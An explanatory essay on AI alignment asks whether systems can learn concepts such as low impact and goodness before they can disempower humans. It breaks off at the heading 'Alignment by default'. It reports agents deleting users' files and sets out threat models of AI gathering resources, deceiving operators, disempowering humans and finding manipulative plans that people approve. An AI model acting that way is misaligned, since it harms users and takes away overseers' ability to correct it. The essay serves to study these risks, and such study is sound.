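# Whether AI systems can robustly learn concepts such as low impact, goodness and happiness before they can disempower humans

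## What the dispute is about

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on an AI system acting on an everyday human concept such as "low impact", "goodness" or "happiness". AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, have long disagreed about whether a system can learn such a concept well enough before it becomes able to disempower humans.

Keeping impact low can take a good deal of knowledge about people, even in a small chore that sounds purely technical. Suppose a person tells an AI agent (a program in which a language model picks actions and carries them out on a computer) to free 50 gigabytes of disk space "with low impact". The disk holds 40,000 temporary files, together about 50 gigabytes, which the web browser will rebuild. It also holds one 50-gigabyte wedding video that nobody has opened in six years. If the agent measured impact by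 the number of files changed, it would wrongly delete the video. It would make the same mistake if it went by the date of last use. A rule to spare large files isn't safe either, because a text file of a few dozen characters may hold the only key to someone's savings. To choose as the owner would, the agent needs to have learned that browsers rebuild their temporary files but a wedding can't be filmed again, that tax offices ask for old receipts, and that people keep voicemails from dead parents.

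AI agents have already destroyed files by accident. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire HDD without permission in catastrophic failure* that Google Antigravity, a coding tool with a built-in agent, deleted a developer's whole D drive while clearing a cache. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) passed on an explanation by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux for a handful of deletions by the model GPT-5.6. Most often, the model had full access to the machine without a sandbox, tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory by mistake. These accidents are weak evidence about the dispute, because a model can aim a command at the wrong target whether or not it can tell an important file from junk. The harder case is an agent whose commands all work as intended but which misjudges which files are important.

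### Concepts and where they come from

A concept here is a way of sorting cases that a system can use in prediction or choice, whether or not it can define it. Most people, for example, can tell chairs from stools without a definition. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very long calculations with billions of adjustable numbers. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes a concept. An ontology is the full set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world, and the relations between them. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, Del Rivo (2024) imagines a system whose ontology includes only fundamental physics. It would have trouble modelling human psychology, which Del Rivo mentions as a possible safety advantage because the system could manipulate people less easily. But it would also have no concept of a "wedding video", only of the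 physical state of a patch of disk.

The dispute is partly about whether an AI system's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to model the world, would resemble ours. One hypothesis is that many human concepts are natural abstractions, meaning summaries of part of the world that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. If so, Del Rivo notes, getting the right concepts into a system might be easy. Learning a human language might also give the system that language's ontology. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, alignment researcher John Wentworth considers the opposite extreme, in which human concepts do not translate faithfully into the system's ontology at all, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. On that assumption, he rules out full alignment with human values. In *A case for AI alignment being difficult*,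 Jessica Taylor expects an AI's concepts to differ from ours, partly because some human concepts are poor for prediction and partly because the machine has a different architecture, but she grants that training on human data could bring the two closer.

A language model learns its concepts in training rather than having them written in by hand. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict text or other data. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If the token that actually follows had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers would lower the penalty, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. The words "don't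 delete that folder, it has my" are followed by "thesis" more often than by "cache", so a model gets a lower penalty if something inside it tracks the difference. Training takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers usually measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is the later training, by examples or rewards, that shapes how it behaves. With examples, people write good responses and gradient descent makes similar ones more probable. With rewards, the model makes an attempt, something scores it, and gradient descent makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. People cannot score millions of attempts, so developers often train a reward model on human judgements and let it do the scoring. Typically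 people see two responses, A and B, and pick the better one. The reward model gives them scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and training adjusts it until

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

comes close to the share of people who prefer A. A lead of one point then stands for a preference of about 73%. In the process the reward model has learned a concept of its own, roughly "response that people like these would pick". That need not be the same concept as "good response".

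A concept that seemed right in training can still fail later. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system trained on and those it later meets. For example, an agent that practised cleaning up students' laptops moves to a hospital server, where the files nobody opens may be old X-rays. Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches for options that score highly on a measure. An agent that compares five million clean-up plans applies much more of it than one that compares five, and has far more chances to find a plan that the measure scores wrongly. A learned concept is robust if it still sorts cases as humans would despite distribution shift and optimization pressure.

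### Low impact and disempowerment

A side effect is a change a system causes that its task did not require. A system has low impact if it does its task with few side effects that matter. The introduction to an interview with Victoria Krakovna about her work on side effects, on the research podcast AXRP (2021), describes an AI that takes control of the power supply or the world's computers to do better at its objective. A powerful system that avoided large effects it did not need would leave the power supply alone, even if its objective were somewhat wrong.

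The trouble sits in the words "that matter". Arbital's *Low impact*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the question of which changes matter value-laden, but holds out the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. (Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano disagree, in comments on the article, about how far people need to understand that core themselves.)

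Disempowering humans means lastingly taking away their ability to correct or stop AI systems and decide their own future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the basic worry as being that very powerful artificial agents with problematic objectives may have incentives to do this by default. AI systems would need to learn concepts such as goodness before then, because a mistaken concept may be permanent once people can no longer switch off the system that holds it.

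### Four questions in one

"Will AI understand what we value?" runs together at least four questions, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

1. Does the system represent the concept at all? An agent whose internal activity tracks only file sizes and dates has nothing that corresponds to "a file that matters to its owner".
2. Does training make that concept, and not a near relative, the one that guides action? Suppose users in training mark the agent down whenever they notice a missing file. "Files that matter" fits those marks, but so does "files whose loss the user notices before the session ends", perhaps better.
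3. Does the concept hold up under optimization pressure? A hard search might find a plan that deletes no photographs and instead compresses every one of them until the faces blur.
4. Does all this happen before the system could disempower humans?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* distinguishes representing a concept from acting on it. It argues that pretraining on human text plausibly gives models human-like representations of "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" very early, but that a system can know what those words mean without being motivated by their meaning.

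The comments on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* contain an example of this confusion. One commenter calls it "obviously false" that an AI would find human values hard to model, since language models already have a very good grasp of them as people express them in words. The exchange also covers goals that refer to whoever holds them. For example, Alice wants food in her own stomach, and an AI that copied her goal word for word would want food in its own. The commenter objects that any capable AI can tell Alice's stomach from its own. The reply is that this is a case of "the AI knows but does not care", because somebody still has to specify the right version as the goal. Both remarks can be true, since the objection is about what the system represents and the reply is about what guides its actions.

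The timing question is about which comes first, a robust concept of low impact or the ability to disempower humans. Suppose that the concept takes an amount of compute *C* to learn, and that the ability takes an amount *D*. The hopeful view is right only if *C* is smaller than *D*, with enough of a gap for people to check the result. This is a simplification, because training methods and data also matter. It also leaves out the effect of capability on the concept itself. A more capable system probably represents human concepts better, but it also searches harder, and the concept has to hold up under that search.

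### Where the disagreement began

Much of the dispute goes back to a disagreement between Christiano, then at OpenAI, and researchers at MIRI, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In a post linked from MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Taylor, who worked at MIRI, listed intuitions to explain why the two sides were pursuing different research. She saw the question as whether to try to align "messy" AI, the kind that gradient descent or brute-force search finds, or to develop "principled" AI from theories similar to Bayesian probability theory, the mathematics of revising beliefs in light of evidence.

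The two sides agreed on a lot. Neither expected an AI to behave well just because it was intelligent. Both thought that a highly intelligent agent could have a silly goal such as making paperclips, that very capable agents would by default gather resources and deceive their operators, and that for most objectives that sound useful, the highest-scoring outcome is weird and bad for people.

MIRI and Christiano disagreed about how much an AI's builders must understand about its reasoning. On the MIRI view, as Taylor describes it, training a network to do something puzzling doesn't explain how it is done, because the network is a black box, and designers who cannot explain why their system reasons as it does cannot give a good explanation of why it would be aligned. Christiano's intuition was that good reasoning may be as messy as biology, and that the success of deep learning (training large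 neural networks) suggests that machines do best when they learn the rules of reasoning. He therefore wanted to start with whatever techniques produce capable AI and look for either a way to make equally capable aligned AI from them or a clear reason why nobody can.

Taylor's example of such a reason is that statistics offers good guarantees for a learner when later cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, but these guarantees lapse when the two sets are easy to tell apart. Nothing in the training data then distinguishes a model that will generalize from one that won't. Even if an agent has sorted ten thousand laptop files correctly, it remains uncertain what it will do on the hospital server. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the agent will fail, since people regularly apply concepts to new situations without one.

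In a follow-up on MIRI's motives, Taylor distinguished between the parts of a system's reasoning that its designers understand and the parts they don't. Her examples include AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its designers understand the search through possible moves and the training by self-play, but not how its network picks out promising moves. MIRI worried that in very powerful systems, the real planning would happen in the parts nobody understands and would be directed at a goal that people hadn't chosen. The system's representation of "a file that matters" would presumably be in those parts too.

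The camps were never as clearly divided as this suggests. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), written at MIRI, surveyed eight areas of research on learning systems, with a focus on specifying the right objectives and avoiding harm when the objective is slightly wrong. Taylor found all the intuitions on her list at least somewhat compelling. A summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of his remaining disagreements with MIRI as "messy" and not yet made precise by anyone.

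### The main positions

On the most hopeful view, systems that learn from human data acquire the relevant concepts well before they become dangerous, and post-training can then make those concepts govern behaviour. Some people accept the first claim but reject the second, and expect a system that knows what people value but pursues something else. Yudkowsky worries that a concept of low impact learned from labelled examples will fail in some odd case once a capable planner searches for options that satisfy it. Those who doubt that human concepts are natural abstractions think a faithful version may never form in the system. One could also expect a robust concept to form, but only in systems that can already disempower humans. Some think the first powerful systems do not need a full concept of goodness. One commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, for example, would have the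 system do what its makers mean and check with them when the stakes are high or the meaning is unclear.

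## Why these concepts may depend on the rest of human thought

An AI system might learn "low impact" or "goodness" in isolation, much as it might learn "triangle", or it might also have to learn a great deal else about how people think. Three independent arguments support the second possibility. The first is that human values are complex, in that even the shortest full description of them is long. The second, from Yudkowsky, is that the boundaries of these concepts depend partly on the mind that draws them. The third and oldest comes from moral philosophy, where John McDowell argued that someone who doesn't share an evaluative outlook may be unable to see what the cases covered by an evaluative word have in common.

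### The complexity of value

"Complexity" has an exact meaning here. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : program p outputs x }

A list of a million sevens has a tiny K because one line of code prints it, while a list of a million rolls of a fair die almost certainly has a large K because no much shorter program would reproduce it. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount. The complexity of value is the claim that K is large when x is the full set of judgements a person would make about which outcomes are better than others.

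In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky argues for this dependence with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until an outcome its user has specified comes about. The user's mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user picks out her body on a scan and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. The user wanted her to be alive, unhurt, not traumatized and still in touch with the people she knows. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather the dog lived too.

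Each condition added to the wish rules out one bad way of granting it but leaves others. Yudkowsky grants that a person's judgements have finite complexity, because a brain is finite, but he concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a note added in 2024, he writes that the essay is about the complexity of what one would have to get a system to want, and he objects to readers who take it to mean that an AI would struggle to understand or predict human values. On that reading, the essay bears only on how complex a goal builders have to give a system, not on whether the system will represent goodness.

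The pump also searches unusually hard. In effect, it multiplies the ordinary probability of each future by that future's chance of escaping a reset. Suppose firefighters carry the mother out in one future in ten, and a gas main explosion throws her out in one in a million. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the user's settings make it over 100,000 times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset. A user who accepted any distance over 30 metres within 20 minutes would nearly always get the firefighters, while one who insisted on 100 metres within five seconds, before any firefighter could arrive, might well get the explosion. A wish therefore needs to specify less of human morality when the search is mild, although people will presumably want more from a powerful AI than what would probably have happened anyway.

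Size alone gives no reason to think that human values won't fit inside a large model. People get their values from their genes and their upbringing, which limits how complex those values can be. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of DNA. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome comes to roughly 775 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up about 180 times as much space. A child who hears 20,000 words a day for twenty years hears 146 million words, or a little under a gigabyte of text. The child also takes in vastly more information by sight, though most of it has little to do with morality.

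This is only partly reassuring, because a compact description can be hard to find and slow to use. A genome produces a person's judgements about burning buildings only through a womb, a body and two decades of growing up, and nobody knows how to read those judgements directly from the DNA.

A better reply is that a concept can have a long description and still be easy to learn. Kaj Sotala makes this point in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, which discusses a 2014 paper by Richard Loosemore. Loosemore was attacking a thought experiment in which an AI told to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Before anyone gave it such a task, the AI would have had to pass many easier tests, such as stacking blocks on request or explaining why a line of a sonnet wouldn't scan with a different word. Passing them requires knowing a lot about what the programmers mean. An AI that ignored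 so much context about happiness would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

Sotala previously argued in work for MIRI that the problem is difficult, but he accepts this criticism. He points out that very few concepts can be completely defined in one sentence, so "happiness is complicated" is a special case of "concepts are complicated". He still thinks that complexity of value is true, but he is less convinced that it implies an AI will get human values wrong. He now defends only what he calls the Weak Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalize correctly than most other concepts. Even this thesis needs a reason why values would be harder to learn than a concept such as "sonnet".

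### Concepts that depend on the judge

In a 2024 comment on Wentworth's post about where the two of them differ, Yudkowsky wrote that he expects an AI's ontology to resemble ours where it serves only to predict the natural world. It wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons there. He expects less resemblance in concepts about actions and what things are good for, and the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the internals of the mind that uses them. For example, whether a proof is easy to understand depends on who is reading it, unlike whether a particle is an electron.

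Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". People sort explanations into easy and hard by how much effort they take, and an AI may not have anything like effort. It might sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. Neither scheme would pick out the explanations that people find easy. Yudkowsky allows that this concept may be general enough for a translation to exist. He is more worried about human values and corrigibility (not resisting when people correct the system or switch it off), both of which he considers heavily reflective. He says most people miss this because they project the concept's boundary onto the environment. Low impact would have the same problem wherever it depends on what matters to people. For example, the wedding video matters because its owner would grieve if it were lost, and the data on the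 disk doesn't include that information.

It isn't obvious which concepts are reflective. In the same discussion, one reader gave "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that are not. Another objected to "marriage", because after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say that a couple was never married while their neighbours say that they were. If "marriage" also depends on who is judging, then so does much of ordinary vocabulary, and reflectivity is less useful for distinguishing values from other concepts.

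A more serious objection is that human reactions are part of an AI's environment. Whether something is easy for humans to understand is a fact about human brains, and a system that predicts what people write and do would benefit from modelling such facts. One commenter compared this to predicting the mistakes students will make on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. Similarly, a system could better predict people's clumsy attempts to explain their values if it at least partly represented what they were trying to explain. Another reader doubted that they are trying to explain anything definite, since what people claim to value often differs from what they pursue, and neither extends coherently to circumstances far from ordinary life. To predict what people write and do, though, a system would need to represent both what they claim to value and what they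 pursue.

An anecdote from Sotala suggests that a person can learn a reflective concept from the outside. He once spoke to someone who reported having no emotional empathy and who had believed, until a rather late age, that people cried as a deliberate tactic to win sympathy. They only realized the pain was real when they asked a partner who was crying in their arms whether it was some kind of game. They now claim a sophisticated intellectual understanding of other people's feelings. This is only one secondhand story, but it offers some support to both sides, because the person eventually got the concept right without sharing the feeling, yet had been socially successful, even charismatic, with the wrong one.

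Machines may therefore still be able to learn reflective concepts. A system that never feels effort or grief could still know about them as facts about human beings, though perhaps later than it learned about electrons. Whether it would act on that knowledge is a separate question. Yudkowsky guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether current training methods can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders choose. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect those methods to do that either.

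### What an outsider could see

McDowell's argument was about people, and his target was non-cognitivism, the view that value judgements express attitudes and do not describe the world. Thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "generous", are a test case for this view because they seem to both describe and evaluate. According to Adam Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists hold that one can separate the descriptive part of a thick concept from the evaluative part and master the descriptive part alone. On this view, an anthropologist with no feelings about cruelty could learn to spot it.

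In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell replied that there may be no separate description to master. Pekka Väyrynen quotes the main passage and reconstructs the reasoning in *Shapelessness in Context*. McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other respect. But he argues that this doesn't mean all cruel acts share something a person could pick out without the concept of cruelty. However many cruel acts someone had listed in neutral terms, there might be no neutral way to group just those acts together. A person who knew only the neutral descriptions would then be unable to tell which new acts were cruel. Philosophers say that the evaluative is "shapeless" with respect to the non-evaluative.

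Väyrynen collects examples from philosophers who find this plausible. Margaret Little counts kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as cruel, but not causing the pain of a spinal tap. Simon Kirchin imagines a young child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, or kind if her teeth are at risk. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, sharing might be kinder even if it harms her teeth, and one can keep adding facts that change the answer.

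In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argues that a kind person handles such cases well through "a reliable sensitivity" to what situations require, rather than by applying a formula. This sensitivity gives the person knowledge. He contrasts it with the instinct of a lioness defending her cubs, because the kind person is aware that the situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason.

McDowell extended the argument to arithmetic, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. A pupil learning to add two sees only finitely many examples, such as 2, 4, 6 and 8. Those examples don't rule out a pupil who continues from 1,000 to 1,004 and sincerely believes that this is the same rule. On McDowell's view, nobody can grasp the rule independently of the inclinations people acquire in learning it, which lead them to continue one way and not another. This is close to the worry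 about distribution shift, since an AI that agrees with people about every case in training might have different inclinations about what counts as continuing in the same way.

The argument does not prove that outsiders cannot learn evaluative concepts. Väyrynen notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against shapelessness, and that the strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that the evaluative is shapeless for all we know. He replies that, for all we know, it isn't. His main criticism is that the examples show nothing special about values. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms either, and "painful" seems just as hard to specify for someone who lacks the concept. Väyrynen is arguing against philosophers who draw large conclusions about ethics from shapelessness, but his point also matters for machine learning. If "horse" has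 no such definition and children still learn it from examples, the lack of one can't be what stops a system from learning "cruel".

Philosophers also dispute whether moral terms could be shapeless, meaning that they lack a pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), stress how much moral judgement depends on descriptive information. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and thinks it wrong, then hears that it saved a life and thinks it right, then hears that many more people died as a result and thinks it wrong again. According to Peter Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012), the three argue that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of what those things are like. Tsu offers a limited defence of shapelessness against them.

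Human learning is some evidence that these concepts can be learned from examples. People learn "cruel" from a limited number of cases and then agree about a great many new ones. Their brains receive only physical signals, so some function, however complicated, maps those signals to their judgments. McDowell could accept this and reply that only a learner with human inclinations would settle on that function. Whether a neural network's inclinations are close enough to ours is then an empirical question.

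An AI trained on human text fits the outsider's role poorly. In the version of the argument that Väyrynen quotes from Debbie Roberts, the outsider would have to learn which things a concept covers without engaging with the evaluations that insiders use it to make. A language model learns from text that contains those evaluations, including people calling particular acts cruel and arguing about borderline cases. The argument is stronger against a system that learned only from video or physics simulations and had to work out which acts are cruel from how bodies move.

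### Whether weak constraints converge

Loosemore thought there was a general reason for the concepts of different minds to agree. In an online discussion of his paper, he imagined a language with a verb that seems to mean "cook". Its speakers use it for rice, bread, meat and tea, but it turns out they also use it for carving initials into a tree and smashing someone's head with a rock, and they insist that this is all one concept. Several people in the debate feared that an AI's concept of "force" or "choice" could be like this verb, matching ours on every example until some disastrous exception.

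Loosemore's answer was that this would not happen to a system that builds each concept from a very large number of weak constraints. A constraint here is a small piece of evidence for or against applying the concept, and none of them is decisive. Psychological manipulation can consist entirely of text, for example, so a crude rule about physical force would miss it. But it involves intentional deception, which has links to harm, which in turn has links to unfriendliness, and the combined pull of all these would put manipulation on the forceful side without anyone having to add it as a special case. He compared the constraints to the molecules of a gas, where the effect of a small group on the whole dwindles to nothing as the group gets smaller. Different minds built on this plan should therefore tend towards the same concepts. (The hypothesis that human concepts are natural abstractions also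 predicts agreement, but because of the structure of the world.)

The gas comparison works only if the errors are nearly independent. Suppose that a verdict is the average of n constraints. Each constraint has an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and the errors of any two constraints have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is zero, 10,000 constraints reduce the variance to σ²/10,000, but if ρ is 0.1, the variance never falls below σ²/10, no matter how many constraints there are. The commenter debating Loosemore made this objection, expressing little confidence that the errors would be uncorrelated. There is good reason to share that doubt, because all of a system's constraints on "force" would come from the same body of human experience. Nobody has ever met a machine that could talk almost anyone into almost anything,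 so the constraints could easily all be wrong about such a machine at once.

Loosemore also proposed a safeguard in which the AI would ask people about any plan that might force something on them, and would drop the plan if even one person objected. The commenter replied that people are easy to manipulate, so a system that searched for plans people would approve of after an explanation would find manipulative ones. Loosemore responded that manipulation conflicts with a vast array of constraints behind friendliness. But this assumes that the system already has the right concept of manipulation, which was the point in dispute.

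He conceded that systems of this kind come without mathematical guarantees, but thought they might be far more reliable in practice than anything with a proof. The commenter, who preferred to plan for the worst case, suggested testing this by putting a system through a series of changes of context and checking whether its concepts survive each one. A good record would be better evidence than success on more examples from the original context, though it would not prove that the next change was safe.

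Values may converge less well than other concepts even among minds that learn in the same way. Sotala discusses a commenter named Eric L., who suggested that human values depend on human needs. An AI might start with ordinary human views about animals and come to value a cow's life as much as a person's. People may be slowly moving in the same direction, but they like meat and have digestive systems adapted to it, while the AI has no such reason to hold back. Sotala also contrasts two hypotheses. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that a system with little computing power to spare would very likely acquire human values if it was taught them consistently as it grew from below human intelligence to human level. The opposite hypothesis is that values have many degrees of freedom, so a system could show human-like values in every test and still extend them in ways most people would reject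 once it was much more intelligent. Sotala doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and thinks his arguments support only the weak version of the difficulty.

### Much of human thought, or all of it

None of these arguments shows that a system needs the entire human ontology to have a usable concept of goodness. No human has the entire ontology, and even a six-year-old who has never heard of mortgages or chemotherapy can tell that it is unkind to tease a classmate about a stammer. Yudkowsky's line about "an entire human morality" is about a device with nearly unlimited power to choose among futures. Even for that device, only the morality has to be complete, and morality is only part of the ontology.

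How much of human thought goodness depends on affects whether a partly trained system could have a usable version of the concept. If goodness required all of human thought, there would be no usable version until the end of training, and earlier tests would tell people almost nothing about the finished concept. By then the system would also know everything else, including how to disempower humans. If goodness requires much of human thought but not all of it, a system should learn to apply the concept in some areas before others. For example, an agent that had learned about weddings but not about tax offices would keep a wedding video but delete tax receipts. Testing could reveal this gap and more training could fill it, but only if somebody thought to test the agent on receipts. Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can predict which values will matter to a plan still applies to gaps that nobody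 has thought of.

Some gaps in a learned concept appear only when the world changes. Sotala mentions that people had to redefine what landowners own after the aeroplane was invented, and to reconsider what copyright should cover as publishing technology changed. To do this, they had to balance private interests against public ones. A system that had learned what "property" used to cover, but not the interests behind it, would have had no good way to revise the concept.

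One commenter on Wentworth's post found hope in how much human concepts depend on one another. A system with a wholly alien ontology could understand neither human values nor human physics books. It would have to redo science from scratch, which would take experiments and a long time, and people could unplug it in the meantime. This is probably right about a wholly alien system, but Yudkowsky predicted that an AI's ontology would match ours in some areas and not in others, with electrons among the likelier matches. A partly trained system like that could learn a lot from a physics textbook while still having a poor idea of what people would grieve over. How likely that is depends on what the system trains on and the order in which it learns things.

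## How systems trained to predict acquire human concepts

In pretraining, a language model gets only text and the −log *p* penalty on each token. This rewards it for representing much of what people mean by words such as "cruel" and "important", even though nobody gives it definitions of them.

Suppose a model has to predict the next word in this passage from an imaginary novel: "Dana had promised not to tell anyone about her brother's illness. At dinner, their aunt asked him how the treatment was going. He put down his fork and stared at". A good guess is "Dana". A model that uses only the frequencies of words that follow "stared at" might give "Dana" a probability of one in a thousand, for a penalty of 6.9. A model that infers that the aunt probably heard about the illness from Dana, who has therefore broken her promise, might give it one in two, for a penalty of 0.7. Something inside the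 second model functions as the concept of betrayal, although the word "betrayal" never appears in the passage.

A model can't avoid this work by memorizing text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible strings of ten tokens, while a large training run might cover 10^13 tokens. Almost every passage longer than a few words is new, so the model has to reuse internal machinery across many passages. Machinery that tracks broken promises lowers the penalty for wrong predictions in novels, divorce filings, advice columns and reports about football transfers, and gradient descent strengthens it a little each time.

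The same arithmetic suggests the order in which a model learns concepts. If a concept matters for one token in ten thousand and lowers the penalty there by two points, it lowers the average penalty by only 0.0002. Grammar and common facts lower it far more, so a model with limited capacity should learn those first. It should also have a usable concept of "angry" well before "condescending". One would expect an agent built on a partly trained model to know about weddings but not about tax receipts.

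A model trained to predict text is rewarded for tracking what each writer means by a word, which is not always the meaning a developer wants. A tobacco company's press release and a cancer charity's leaflet use "responsible" differently, and a model that blended the two uses would predict both documents badly. It predicts better if it learns a separate concept for each use and infers who is writing. The penalty for prediction errors does not mark either concept as the right one.

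### The natural abstraction hypothesis

So a good predictor needs something that functions like a human concept, at least on text like its training text. But people might not be able to find it inside the model, and it might not sort unfamiliar cases as people do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that two models can make exactly the same predictions but have radically different internal structures.

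A system can predict accurately without having a concept that anyone can locate inside it. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives the extreme example of a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation would predict everything the trees do, yet it would have no variable for "tree", so someone would still have to work out which molecules make up a tree. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would likewise contain their values without having a variable for them.

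Real neural networks turn out to be more convenient than this. Researchers have found networks in which "tree" corresponds to the activity of one neuron, or to one direction in the activity of a few neurons, although nobody designed them that way. It happens in networks with different designs and different training data, so Wentworth looked for an explanation in the world and not in the networks. The natural abstraction hypothesis is his answer. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divided it into three claims:

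- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself holds all the information that is relevant far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and machines learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The formal idea behind "relevant far away" is short. Let X be the complete state of a system and Y anything at a distance from it. A summary f(X) carries all the relevant information if

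P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

In words, someone who knows the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows every detail of X.

A litre of air at room temperature and pressure has about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Describing its state completely would take three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or about 1.5 × 10^23 in total. But the volume, the number of molecules and the temperature are enough to predict how hard the air pushes on the walls or how fast it warms a spoon. The rest is irrelevant because the molecules' motion is chaotic. They collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about their positions, until the only information left is about quantities that collisions don't change, such as the total energy. Wentworth gives other examples. A gear consists of a vast number of jiggling atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict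 the rest of the gearbox. A sled's speed could in principle depend on billions of variables, including the phase of the moon, but in practice about a dozen are enough to predict it.

Wentworth and Lorell made the idea more precise by asking when one mind can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another mind. Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent, which is a quantity that the agent infers and does not observe directly. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

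mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about either part from the other. H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Λ, so redundancy means that she could work out Λ from either part alone. Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, if X₁ and X₂ are well-separated portions of the same gas. A single cubic millimetre contains enough molecules for her to determine the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing about the details of one portion from those of another.

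The theorem is that if Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must contain any information that both parts of the gas share, because otherwise it would leave some of the connection between them unexplained. Both parts share the temperature, so Bob's latent must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, so if Alice couldn't recover her concept from X₁, she couldn't be sure of recovering it from Bob's latent.

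The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The majority side is nearly always the same in both. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

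The theorem doesn't prove that AI systems will share human concepts. Natural latents don't exist for every pair of observations, and Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into parts as well as on what will happen. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation from Bob's latent to Alice's may be, so it doesn't rule out a translation too long to fit in the machine. For example, if Bob's latent is the position and velocity of every molecule, then temperature is a function of it, but so are many other things.

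Wentworth and Lorell's argument for convergence in practice is informal. A system that can pass only limited information from one part of its calculation to another should tend to pass on natural latents, since these are the smallest summaries that suffice. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, and that it is a further, non-trivial claim that a trained system's internals will reflect that structure. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of his research programme, gave formal proofs of several earlier theorems but criticized the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

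An AI agent would need the concept of how much a file matters to its owner. To apply the two conditions to this concept, let Λ be how much the file matters, X₁ its name and location, and X₂ the owner's reaction to losing it. A document called "thesis_final" passes the redundancy test because one can infer from the name alone that it matters. A wedding video may well be called "MVI_0042", and it then fails because the name doesn't indicate its importance. One can choose better observations, such as everything the owner has written about the wedding, but the concept is still clearly less natural in this sense than temperature. A system would probably learn it later, and with less certainty that its version matched the owner's.

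### Alignment by default

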